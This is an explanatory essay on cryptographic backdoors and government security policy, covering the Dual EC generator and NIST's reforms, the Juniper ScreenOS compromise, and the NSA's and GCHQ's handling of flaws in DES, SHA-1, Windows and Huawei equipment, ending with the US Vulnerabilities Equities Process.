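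The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly and be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST now identifies the NSA as the designer or co-author of anything the NSA contributes, accepts proposed changes only in writing, and answers public comments publicly. NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC and more than three times as many by 2019.

NIST's formal relationship with the NSA has changed less. Under the 1989 memorandum, NIST could not act during a dispute over a new technique, and Felten thought this might have given the NSA a veto. The 2010 replacement dropped that provision but still had the joint working group review new techniques before the public saw them. Federal law continued to require NIST to consult the NSA. Kelsey doubted that new procedures would be enough to stop another Dual EC. He put more faith in NIST's expertise and in a staff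 that now expected attacks on standards from the inside.

### Was the backdoor deliberate?

Johnson's email is probably the best evidence of how the NSA made Q. If Q was the public key for a random private key, whoever generated Q also had the private key, at least briefly, and could have calculated the trapdoor value from it.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer who took part in the attacks on real software, makes this argument in the podcast debate *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2024). He thinks there are too many suspicious facts for all to be coincidences. The NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q, resisted a correction that would have closed the trapdoor, and reportedly paid for Dual EC to become a default, while running a programme to weaken commercial encryption.

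Justin Schuh, a security engineer who once worked in the NSA's defensive arm, agrees that Dual EC looks like a backdoor but does not believe the agency intended one. He argues that the NSA would rather leave a capability unused than have it discovered, and that it would not have chosen something so clumsy or let defensive staff attach their names to it and suffer harassment when the story came out. He thinks Dual EC was ugly old technology from government devices, which the agency pushed through a standards body because official purchasing rules required it.

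Some of the record supports him. The NSA did tell NIST that existing devices needed validation, and Kelsey also thought a generator this slow was a strange place for a backdoor. The NSA's refusal to explain the points proves little, because the agency rarely explains its choices. In the 1970s it improved the Data Encryption Standard cipher without giving its reasons.

Schuh's argument about caution is less convincing. The CIA and the NSA had weakened Crypto AG's machines for decades, at much greater risk to the salesmen who carried them. There was also little risk that anyone would prove Dual EC had a backdoor, since nobody can show from P and Q alone that the designer kept a secret. The argument that nobody would use such a slow generator is difficult to reconcile with paying RSA to make it a default. George made the same argument in his talk, predicting that no one else would adopt something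 so slow and ugly. Neither of them explains the payment.

Schuh also considers it significant that the NSA, which normally refuses to comment, sent George to deny the accusation. But George had retired in 2011, three years before his talk, and it is not clear that he was speaking for the agency. Thomas Ptacek, one of the podcast's hosts, recounts George's explanation that the NSA took the points from its constant supply of random numbers and so could not reconstruct them. Even if that is true, a random number used to make Q would have been the private key, and someone would have had to discard it.

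Schuh's strongest point is that the budget document probably came from the agency's intelligence side, while Dual EC came from its defensive side, which did not take orders from the intelligence side. Green suggests that a small group could have designed the generator to meet secret requirements and told everyone else to trust them. George and his colleagues could then have promoted it in good faith. Ptacek proposes that the defensive side built a way for the government to recover its own encrypted messages, and that the intelligence side saw other uses for it. No document directly supports either version. But the NSA had mixed the two roles before. According to Kostyuk and Landau, it once had someone from signals intelligence in the information-security seat on its joint working group with NIST, an arrangement that ended in 1997.

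Neither Schuh nor Green is entirely reliable on the documents. Schuh has avoided reading the leaked files, partly for fear of breaking his obligations to his former employer, and questions whether they are authentic. Green replies that the newspapers showed them to the NSA before publication and that the agency did not call them forgeries. Green also claims that the NSA ran the validation programme, but according to the 2014 review, NIST established it.

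A deliberate backdoor is a much more likely explanation than an accident, although many of the people who promoted Dual EC probably did not know about the backdoor. An accident could account for the unexplained points, the bias or the validation rule, but it accounts much less well for the combination of the ban on discussing a safer Q and the payment to RSA.

Early in 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers discovered the possible trapdoor. He called its failure to do so regrettable, and accepted that the cost of replacing the generator in Defense Department equipment had not been a good enough reason to keep it. He also acknowledged that the episode had cast suspicion on the agency's other work on standards. He did not reveal how the NSA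 had made Q or whether it had kept the private key. Most of the accusations concern what the agency did before the discovery, which his apology did not cover.

### Trust in NIST and the NSA afterwards

In Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher and another of the seven experts, notes that few people may have used Dual EC but calls the harm to NIST's credibility "considerable". Other standards that NIST had developed with the NSA now needed checking too.

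NIST nevertheless remained the world's main source of cryptographic standards. Its call for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers drew 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. Kostyuk and Landau interviewed cryptographers and NIST staff to find out why NIST kept this position, and they attribute it partly to goodwill that NIST had earned earlier.

NIST had lost and regained cryptographers' trust once before the Dual EC scandal. In 1994 it approved the NSA's Clipper chip, an encryption system whose keys the government would hold, after receiving 2 comments in favour and 318 against. Three years later it began an open competition for a new general-purpose cipher. Researchers around the world published attacks on one another's designs, and the NSA did not enter. The winning cipher, designed by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard and is now used almost everywhere.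 NIST could respond to the Dual EC scandal by returning to open competition, which cryptographers already liked.

Kostyuk and Landau also argue that no other organisation could take NIST's place. ISO admits only national standards bodies, ANSI's fees keep academics out, and a European effort in the early 2000s was a research project with no plan to replace NIST. A cryptographer from Asia told them that a design chosen by NIST is used worldwide, which is a good reason to submit one whether or not the designer trusts NIST. The number of submissions is therefore a better measure of NIST's importance than of its reputation.

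Their interviews may also favor NIST somewhat. Steve Lipner, who described Dual EC as something that "happened" to the agency, chaired a federal board that advises it, and Landau had served on the same board. Daniel Bernstein continued to suspect private channels between NIST and the NSA, but they considered him an outlier. He and other critics could still test the ciphers in an open competition without having to trust whoever ran it.

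The NSA had a harder time. In 2013 it published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and Kelsey's 2015 slides listed them among the designs that NIST would encourage the agency to take to conferences and standards bodies. The NSA proposed them to ISO, where they met resistance from experts from several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel. Some cited Dual EC and the Snowden documents, and many were dissatisfied with the NSA's explanation of its design choices. Although outside cryptographers had not broken the full ciphers and the NSA offered to drop the weaker versions, ISO's delegates voted in 2018 to abandon the proposal. Later that year, another ISO committee adopted both ciphers in standards for radio identification tags.

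## How Juniper's ScreenOS was turned against its users

ScreenOS was the operating system of NetScreen firewalls from the American company Juniper Networks, which controlled the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network. They also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between two sites as it crosses the internet. An eavesdropper who could break that encryption could read whatever one office sent to another.

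Juniper bought NetScreen for $4 billion in 2004. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), customers included major banks, nine of the ten top telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department. A 2011 GCHQ document that Snowden leaked described secret methods for attacking at least 13 NetScreen models, and the NSA knew about these methods.

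### From Dual EC's arrival to the disclosure

Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008, fourteen months after two Microsoft researchers publicly demonstrated the trapdoor. It used its own point Q instead of the NSA's and has never explained how it generated that point.

In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. The new point appeared in ScreenOS 6.3.0r12 in August and 6.2.0r15 in September. For more than three years, Juniper unknowingly distributed it to customers in official releases. By April 2013, when Juniper released 6.3.0r17, someone had also added a master password that gave administrator access to any device running the altered software. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* gives these dates, based on an examination of dozens of versions of ScreenOS.

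In October 2013, after the Snowden articles, Juniper told customers that its use of Dual EC should be safe because ScreenOS used Juniper's own points and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator. But the latest versions contained the intruder's Q, and the second generator never ran.

On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. It warned that an attacker could log in as an administrator or decrypt VPN traffic, and that customers had no way to detect the decryption. It released patches but explained very little.

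Outside researchers found the altered constant within two days by comparing the patched software with the old version. *Juniper* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Adam Langley, describes how. One long number had changed, and the numbers just before it were the constants of P-256, the curve that Dual EC normally uses. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann found that the software treated the changed number as the x-coordinate of a point. He also found an error message about an "EC PRNG" (elliptic-curve random-number generator). Langley's tentative explanation was that Juniper had adopted a backdoored generator and replaced its constant, and that someone had then broken in and replaced it again.

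If the second generator had masked Dual EC's output, as Juniper said it did, changing Q would not have let anyone decrypt traffic.

### The second generator that never ran

*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2016) explained what had gone wrong. Several of the researchers had earlier attacked Dual EC in web software.

The second generator, X9.31, was an older government-approved design that ScreenOS 6.1 had used without Dual EC. It uses a cipher to turn a key and a seed into random-looking output. Someone who saw only that output could not recover a point on Dual EC's curve, so the trapdoor value would have been useless.

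ScreenOS 6.2 appeared to handle each request for random data in four steps:

1. It set a counter to 0.
2. Dual EC wrote 32 bytes into a temporary store. ScreenOS copied 8 of them to use as the seed for X9.31 and the other 24 to use as its key.
3. X9.31 wrote 8 new bytes over the start of the store and added 8 to the counter. It repeated this until the counter reached 32, by which time it had replaced everything in the store.
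4. ScreenOS supplied the contents of the store as random data.

The error was that the second step used the same counter for its own copying and left it at 32. This made X9.31 appear finished before it had started, so it produced no output. ScreenOS instead supplied the raw Dual EC output that was still in the store.

A separate counter would have prevented this, because X9.31 would then have overwritten the store. A separate store would also have kept the raw output hidden. It might have made the failure easier to notice too, because the device would have had no fresh random data to supply, whereas the shared store always gave it 32 random-looking bytes.

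The mistake is hard to see because each procedure looks reasonable by itself. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in this code missed it before another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, found it.

### From raw output to decrypted traffic

An eavesdropper also has to see the raw output. Two VPN devices agree on encryption keys through a protocol called Internet Key Exchange (IKE). Each side openly sends a random number, called a nonce, to make the connection unique. Each side also picks a private number and sends a public value computed from it.

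For example, suppose both sides compute powers of 5 and keep the remainder after dividing by 23. The firewall picks 6 as its private number and sends 8, the remainder of 5⁶. The other device picks 15 and sends 19, the remainder of 5¹⁵. The firewall raises 19 to the power 6, the other device raises 8 to the power 15, and both get a remainder of 2, their shared secret. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot find the secret. But an eavesdropper who can predict the firewall's private number can calculate the secret just as the firewall does.

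ScreenOS took its nonces and its private numbers from the same generator. An attacker who knew the trapdoor value for Q could use a nonce to recover Dual EC's state, run the generator forward to the private number and compute the shared secret. Keys from this first exchange protect IKE's second exchange, so the attacker could decrypt that too, repeat the attack if necessary and read the VPN traffic.

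The attack needs at least 26 bytes from one block of output, but ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, as most devices using IKE do. An attacker would have to guess the other 12 bytes of the x-coordinate, which have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values. Version 6.2 lengthened the nonce to 32 bytes, with 30 from one block and 2 from the next, which is ideal for an attacker.

The order of generation mattered too, since the trapdoor reveals only later output. ScreenOS 6.2 generated nonces before private numbers, although it sent each nonce after the public value derived from the private number. It made nonces in advance and filled their queue before the queues of private numbers. In a simple setup, a device that had just started would generate four nonces and then two private numbers. Its first connection would use the first nonce and the first private number, which was the fifth value generated. The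 attacker could therefore decrypt that connection without having seen any other.

This did not always work, because a burst of connections could empty the queues, or a device that used several types of key exchange could have old private numbers left over. In either case, the attacker would need a nonce from an earlier connection.

Some customers were also protected by the way their devices proved their identity. Under IKEv1, the older version of the protocol, devices could encrypt their nonces, which stopped the attack. If they used a shared password instead, the attacker also had to guess it, though many passwords were weak and the attacker could test guesses against recorded traffic. IKEv2, the newer version, was easier to attack because its encryption keys did not depend on the password.

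### How the researchers tested the attack

The team bought a Juniper SSG 550M, generated its own Q with a known trapdoor value, and put that point into ScreenOS 6.3.0r12. It also changed the expected answer to a built-in self-test and corrected a simple checksum. The device accepted the altered software because it had no certificate installed for checking Juniper's digital signature.

In a draft of *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues report setting up three VPN connections: one using IKEv1 with a shared password, one using IKEv1 with a digital certificate and one using IKEv2 with a shared password. They recorded the traffic and decrypted every connection using only its own packets. In the IKEv1 password test, they already knew the password, which a real attacker would have had to guess.

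The experiment proves that someone with the right trapdoor value could read the traffic just by listening. It cannot show that the intruder did, and no victims have come forward, but it is hard to think of another reason to replace Q secretly.

The draft also describes a small programming error that would have helped an eavesdropper find suitable targets. ScreenOS dropped leading zeros from Dual EC's output, so the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero. A zero in either position showed that the device was not using Juniper's version of Dual EC. A device with properly random nonces would have only about a 1 per cent chance of producing 590 in a row with no zero in either position. A long run without these zeros could therefore reveal that a device ran Dual EC, but not whose Q it was using.

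### What the 2008 changes leave unexplained

The intruder needed to change only Q's x-coordinate and the self-test's expected answer, because Juniper's own 2008 release had already made the rest of the attack possible.

| Feature | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | X9.31 | Dual EC, then X9.31 | Introduced the trapdoor |
| New seed for X9.31 | Every 10,000 requests | Every request | Made every request run Dual EC |
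| Counter | Used in one procedure | Shared by two | Skipped X9.31 |
| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Exposed enough output |
| Nonces made in advance | No | Yes | Often made one connection enough |

The attack required all of the first four changes, which is suspicious, but most of them have plausible innocent explanations. The draft estimates that Dual EC takes about 125 times as long as X9.31, so preparing nonces in advance would have reduced delays. A programmer rewriting the generator to produce 32 bytes might have lengthened the nonces to match. Sharing a counter is poor practice but a believable mistake. The researchers found no cryptographic advantage in nonces longer than 20 bytes, but this does not show that anyone lengthened them to leak more output.

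It is also unclear whether anyone could exploit ScreenOS before 2012. If the NSA had a trapdoor value for the standard Q, it would not have worked on Juniper's Q. An attacker would have needed the value for Juniper's Q, and Juniper has provided no evidence that it generated that Q in a way that prevented anyone from knowing the value.

Juniper's engineers may have distrusted Dual EC, added two sensible protections and accidentally disabled one of them. Alternatively, someone may have designed the protections to fail. The software alone is not enough to tell which happened. Juniper's internal emails, its record of code changes and its engineers' accounts might be, but Juniper has not made them public.

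### What the government certifications covered

ScreenOS passed two kinds of government-backed evaluation after Juniper added Dual EC. The first was validation of its cryptography under FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #1169* (2009) covered ScreenOS 6.2.0r3a on two NetScreen models. The certificate lists an approved random-number generator but not Dual EC. Cryptsoft, which republishes details of these certificates, shows another from July 2012 for version 6.3r6.

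The approved generator was X9.31. Juniper Networks' *NetScreen-ISG 1000 and NetScreen-ISG 2000 Security Policy* (2010), the public document that accompanied the 2009 certificate, describes a self-test that ran X9.31 on a fixed input and checked the answer. The device also ran statistical tests on random numbers when it started. The X9.31 code could pass its self-test because it worked correctly when the device called it, and raw Dual EC output could pass the statistical tests because it looks random. The laboratory would have had to trace where the numbers in real connections came from to find the error.

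The second kind of evaluation used the Common Criteria, an international set of rules for assessing security products. The American scheme belongs to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), and its reports on ScreenOS name NIST and the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate on their covers. The NSA therefore helped vouch for ScreenOS, although the reports state that they are not an endorsement by any government agency. A contractor, SAIC, did the testing, and staff from other outside organisations checked its work.

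NIAP's *Validation Report Juniper Networks Security Appliances* (2010) covered ScreenOS 6.2.0r3 on 11 models. The evaluators ran a sample of Juniper's own tests on five models, 374 test cases in all, and added tests of logins, passwords and administrators' permissions. They also looked up known vulnerabilities in earlier versions. The assessment was supposed to consider accidental and deliberate errors in the code, and one of the standards ScreenOS passed was called "minimally complex internals". But on cryptography, the report's summary notes only that the devices had FIPS 140-2 validation.

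Two years later, NIAP's *Validation Report Juniper Networks Security Appliances* (2012) approved version 6.3.0r6 at a lower level of scrutiny. This time the evaluators did test encrypted VPN sessions, but a session works normally even when its keys are predictable, so the test would not reveal the flaw. The evaluation also assumed that the threat from attackers looking for exploitable vulnerabilities was low, a strange assumption for a firewall that the military used.

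Both evaluations missed the skipped generator. They could not have found the intruder's Q, because the versions they covered came before it. The 2012 certificate is dated 28 June, less than two months before Juniper released the first version known to contain the new point. According to the certificate database sec-certs, it remained valid until November 2014, and its listing gave the product simply as "ScreenOS Version 6.3". A customer who checked the list in 2013 could easily have thought the certificate covered the compromised release.

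The NSA had been more directly involved in evaluating NetScreen in 2003, five years before ScreenOS included Dual EC. NIAP's *NetScreen Appliances Validation Report* describes an evaluation by SAIC and "elements of the National Security Agency". No public evidence shows that NSA staff examined the flawed generator during the later evaluations, or that they knew about the error.

### Who changed Q

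In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) attributed the intrusions to what it believed was "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". It has not publicly named the state. The attacker had gained access to a private Juniper network and could read and change the ScreenOS source code. Juniper hired an outside firm to investigate and reported the attack to the FBI.

Bloomberg identified the attackers as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It cited two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had seen. According to Bloomberg, the hackers stole ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. They soon returned and changed Q on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed a break-in that year and another in 2014, but thought the hackers only wanted trade secrets. China's foreign ministry objected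 to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

The attribution is plausible because it comes from people close to the investigation, but outsiders cannot check it. Bloomberg's account also gets some dates wrong. It places the master password in 2014, although the researchers found it in software from April 2013, and it says NIST standardised Dual EC in 2008 rather than 2006. These errors don't refute the claim about APT 5, but they are a reason to treat the details cautiously. One group may also have changed Q and another added the password, as Langley noted at the time.

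### What Congress learned

In June 2020, Senator Wyden and 15 other members of Congress asked Juniper what its investigation had found. Wyden's office complained in *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks* that the company had promised a full investigation but never publicly accounted for the incident. Juniper replied in writing in July that it relied heavily on NIST standards, but did not explain why it had chosen Dual EC over the alternatives.

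Juniper told Congress that it had added Dual EC at a customer's request, SecurityWeek reported. The company did not name the customer or say whether it was a government agency, and said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

Bloomberg identified the customer as the Defense Department, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. They said the department, which includes the NSA, made some future contracts conditional on Dual EC. Some engineers were worried because they knew about the suspected backdoor, but Juniper agreed in order to keep a large customer. The department declined to discuss this.

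If Bloomberg is right, it is odd that Juniper's certificates did not cover Dual EC. Matthew Green, one of the researchers who studied ScreenOS, made this point in a thread that Muffett reproduced in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*. He concluded that there was more to the story than the NSA asking Juniper to adopt a NIST standard. Juniper could not have certified Dual EC with its own Q anyway, because FIPS 140-2 required the NSA's points. Whoever asked for the generator apparently accepted a version without official validation.

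Congress learned even less from the NSA. In 2018 senior officials told Wyden's staff that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC. Lawmakers demanded a copy in 2021, according to *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from Representative Lynch's office. They also asked whether the NSA had known of a backdoor when it submitted the generator to NIST. A Wyden aide later told Bloomberg that the agency could no longer find the report, and Wyden said the NSA had refused to answer his questions about its role.

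### Changing the lock instead of stealing the key

The intruder replaced Q, which created a new trapdoor for the intruder and shut out anyone who had been using the old one. People who object to secret access for governments usually worry that someone will steal the key, but this intruder did not need Juniper's trapdoor value or even need to know whether anyone had it.

Juniper told Wyden that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Green told CyberScoop that this was technically true, because the hackers had not used Dual EC to break into the company. But they apparently used their access to alter the algorithm and spy on customers.

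A better argument in Juniper's defence is that someone who could rewrite ScreenOS could have weakened it even if it had never contained Dual EC, as the master password shows. Both changes also survived until the same review in 2015, so it is not clear that the altered Q lasted longer because it was better hidden. But the altered Q was much harder for rivals to exploit. The security company Fox-IT claimed to have found the master password within six hours, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. Finding the new Q did not reveal the trapdoor value needed to exploit it, so the intruder had taken over a NOBUS ("nobody but us") backdoor for its own exclusive use.

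Juniper's first patch restored its original Q and left Dual EC in place. This shut out the intruder, but anyone who knew the old trapdoor value would have regained access. After press coverage of the researchers' findings, Juniper announced in January 2016 that it would remove Dual EC from ScreenOS.

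## Cases in which signals intelligence agencies improved or reported security

Crypto AG and Dual EC are well known because they were scandals, but on their own they are a misleading guide to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that came out of the US government's 1973 request for proposals. IBM designed it after a bank asked for a way to protect messages from cash machines. The NSA advised on the design, and DES became an American standard in 1977. Many people then suspected for more than a decade that the NSA had put a backdoor in it.

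### DES: stronger tables and a shorter key

DES scrambles 64 bits of a message at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes some of the message with some of the key and looks up the results in eight tables called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. Without the tables, an attacker could write the whole cipher as simple equations and solve them, much as they could with a single shift register. IBM published the tables but did not explain how it had chosen them, so people suspected a backdoor.

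The explanation emerged after the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir published a new attack in 1990. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* describes how an attacker can get a machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and then follow the difference instead of the messages. This helps because the key cancels out of the difference. Suppose two messages contain 1011 and 1000 at some point, and the cipher adds the key bits 0110 to both, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The results are 1101 and 1110, which differ in the last two places, as the originals did and as they would with any other key.

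Only the tables make the difference hard to follow. If a table usually turned a particular input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker could predict how the difference would change through most of the cipher and work out the key from the result.

IBM's designers had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974. Coppersmith, who helped design the DES tables, published the design rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). For any input difference, a table has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and no more than eight of them may produce the same output difference. An attacker's prediction of the output difference is therefore right at most a quarter of the time at each table. If the difference has to pass through 18 tables, for example, the whole prediction succeeds at most about once in 69 billion attempts, treating the tables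 as independent. Biham and Shamir's best attack on DES was impractical because the victim's own machine had to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker.

Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own cipher, but the tables are public, so anyone can check that they follow the rules he described. Other researchers had already worked out several of those rules from the tables.

It is less clear how much credit the NSA deserves. Heninger attributes the change in the tables to the agency, and the NSA's declassified history also credits the agency with helping to strengthen them. Coppersmith presents the work as IBM's and mentions only technical advice from the NSA. He confirms that talks with the agency led to the decision to keep the rules secret. Publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage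 over other countries.

The NSA also weakened DES by getting IBM to shorten the key. IBM had started with 64 bits, the agency wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys, so the change made trying every key 256 times faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found a DES key in 56 hours and could have tried every key in about nine days. The same machine would have needed six and a half years to try every 64-bit key, but less than an hour to try every 48-bit key.

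Both changes suited an agency with a large budget. Better tables protected DES against rivals with clever attacks, while the short key left it open to anyone with enough computers, which in the 1970s probably meant a few governments. This was an early example of the kind of weakness Hayden described, which takes "four acres of Cray" computers to exploit. However, the key length was public. The American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman complained that it was too short before DES was even a standard. Users who were worried could encrypt everything three times, which Coppersmith notes made a search of the keys hopeless.

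### A correction without an explanation

In the 1990s the NSA corrected one of its own designs, again without giving its reasons. The Secure Hash Algorithm, which NIST published in 1993, reduces a document to a 160-bit fingerprint. People sign the fingerprint instead of the whole document, so if a forger can make two documents with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. NIST announced in 1994 that the NSA had found a flaw, and published the corrected version, SHA-1, in 1995.

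The correction added one operation to the step that expands 16 words of 32 bits into 80 words. The original version made each new word by adding earlier words together bit by bit, so the first bit of a new word depended only on the first bits of earlier words, the second bit only on the second bits, and so on. A forger's change in one position therefore stayed in that position, where it was easy to control. SHA-1 also rotates the bits of each new word by one place, which spreads the change to other positions.

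In 1998, two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, found the probable reason for the correction. They showed how to make two documents with the same fingerprint under the original algorithm in about 2⁶¹ steps, when a sound design should require 2⁸⁰. Their attack did not work on SHA-1, the corrected version. Joux and others produced a matching pair for the original algorithm in 2004, but nobody did so for SHA-1 until 2017, so the correction delayed this by about 12 years.

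The NSA lost little by making the change. The US government was about to rely on the algorithm for its own digital signatures, and a weak hash function helps forgers much more than eavesdroppers.

### The Windows certificate flaw

The NSA told Microsoft about a flaw that allowed a new way to forge certificates, and Microsoft fixed it on 14 January 2020. By reporting the flaw, the NSA gave up something useful, because forged certificates can help an intelligence agency spy. Flame, spying software that researchers discovered in 2012, spread in the Middle East by using a forged certificate to pose as an update from Microsoft. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed it.

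A certificate is a signed file used to verify a website or a program. Windows accepts certificates signed by a short list of authorities, each identified by its public key. With elliptic curves, an authority makes its public key by multiplying an agreed starting point by a secret number. On the small curve used earlier to explain Dual EC, an authority could start from (5, 1), choose 3 as its secret number and publish (10, 6) as its public key.

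Windows 10 checked that the public key matched but did not check the starting point, so a forger could claim that the starting point was (10, 6) and the secret number was 1. One times (10, 6) is (10, 6), so the public key looked right, and the forger could sign anything in the authority's name without knowing its real secret number, 3. The forgery was just as easy on a full-sized curve.

The NSA reported a flaw in Windows to Microsoft and, for the first time, took public credit for doing so, partly to build trust. It did not reveal how long it had known about the flaw. Anyone who found the flaw could use it, and outside researchers were producing forgeries within about a day of the patch. Keeping it secret would have put the Defense Department's own computers at risk, because the department had ordered them moved to Windows 10 in 2016.

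### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

GCHQ had even less reason to protect flaws in equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that had supplied British telephone networks since the mid-2000s. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where engineers searched its hardware and software for weaknesses. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, who needed British security clearance.

A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the engineers who checked the company's equipment. The government kept them as Huawei employees because that gave them full access to the company's code and designers, but it gave GCHQ more control. From 2014, a senior GCHQ official chaired an oversight board that included the government, the telephone companies and Huawei. The board published annual reports, and outside auditors checked whether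 Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

The reports became steadily more critical. In 2018 the board could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment was safe to use. The 2019 report counted several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems that the centre had passed on to telephone companies the year before. One product contained 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four versions, some of which were old and had publicly known flaws. The engineers also could not confirm that the code Huawei had shown them was the code running in British networks, because they could not reliably rebuild one from the other.

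The board blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them. This verdict was fairly credible, because a British agency had little reason to clear China of sabotage. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, but the immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut off the company's supply of chips.

GCHQ benefited from getting the flaws fixed. British networks depended on Huawei's equipment, and China was probably in a better position to exploit it, since it could demand Huawei's help. The engineers who found the flaws also worked for Huawei, so GCHQ would have had trouble hiding one from the company. But an agency has some reason to keep quiet about flaws in a rival's products. Documents Snowden leaked show that the NSA broke into Huawei's own network, partly to learn how to spy on other countries that bought its equipment.

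### The Windows flaw that the NSA kept

The NSA made the opposite choice about a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. An attacker could take control of a machine by sending a message that overflowed the memory set aside for the message, without anyone clicking on anything. According to the Washington Post, the NSA used its tool for this attack, EternalBlue, for more than five years.

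The NSA lost control of EternalBlue, one of its hacking tools, and warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded payment and spread by itself between computers. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

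The NSA was not solely responsible, because the victims could have installed Microsoft's patch, but they had only two months to do so. A warning in 2012 would have given them five years, and WannaCry would have infected far fewer machines. The agency had assumed that nobody else would find the flaw, and it may have been right, but it also had to keep its own tool from being stolen.

### How the American government decides what to disclose

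The government has a formal procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps. An agency that finds an unknown flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to explain how disclosure would affect their work. If the agencies cannot agree, a board votes. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the manufacturer should learn of it within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year.

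The board includes the CIA and the NSA as well as departments with more interest in defence, such as Homeland Security and Energy. It has no members from outside the government. The NSA's defensive arm originally ran the secretariat. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), a redacted copy of the 2010 rules, required the secretariat to stay "neutral and independent" of the NSA's interests.

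The White House published new rules in November 2017, which The Washington Times (2017) linked to concern about stolen hacking tools. Under these rules, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, but the rules give no formula for doing so. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even manufacturers struggle to estimate the risk because they do not know everywhere their code ends up.

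The White House defended keeping some flaws secret on the grounds that very capable adversaries might otherwise go undetected. This is a reasonable argument for having a review process, but many flaws can bypass it. The board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government on similar terms. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* quotes a critic who says such agreements are reportedly very common in this market. The 2010 rules also exempted flaws found before the rules took effect, though agencies were still expected to submit especially dangerous ones.

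The process has not always worked as written, either. Michael Daniel, who advised Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and did so internally. If the Post's dates are right, the NSA acquired EternalBlue during that period, so other agencies probably had no say in the original decision to keep it.

The results are hard to judge. The government has claimed to disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. The only annual figures it has released, in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, show 39 disclosures in the 2023 financial year, including ten flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The office did not reveal how many flaws the board kept secret, and it does not know how many of the 39 were patched. Even an accurate percentage would give EternalBlue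 the same weight as a minor bug.

A president can also change almost all of this at will. Policy analyst Andi Wilson noted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that "this is policy not law", and Congress has since put only the reporting requirements into law. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change because AI is about to uncover a large number of new flaws.

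It is unclear whether the VEP covers mathematical attacks on ciphers as well as mistakes in products. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that it probably does not cover them. The question became urgent that year, when AI companies privately told the government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The 2010 rules mention flaws in "any cryptographic function" that the NSA has approved, and the 2017 version has a similar clause. But anyone who finds such a flaw must report it to the NSA, which is then responsible for submitting it. The clause therefore gives the most control to the agency that would benefit most from secrecy, and it does not apply to ciphers that the NSA never approved.

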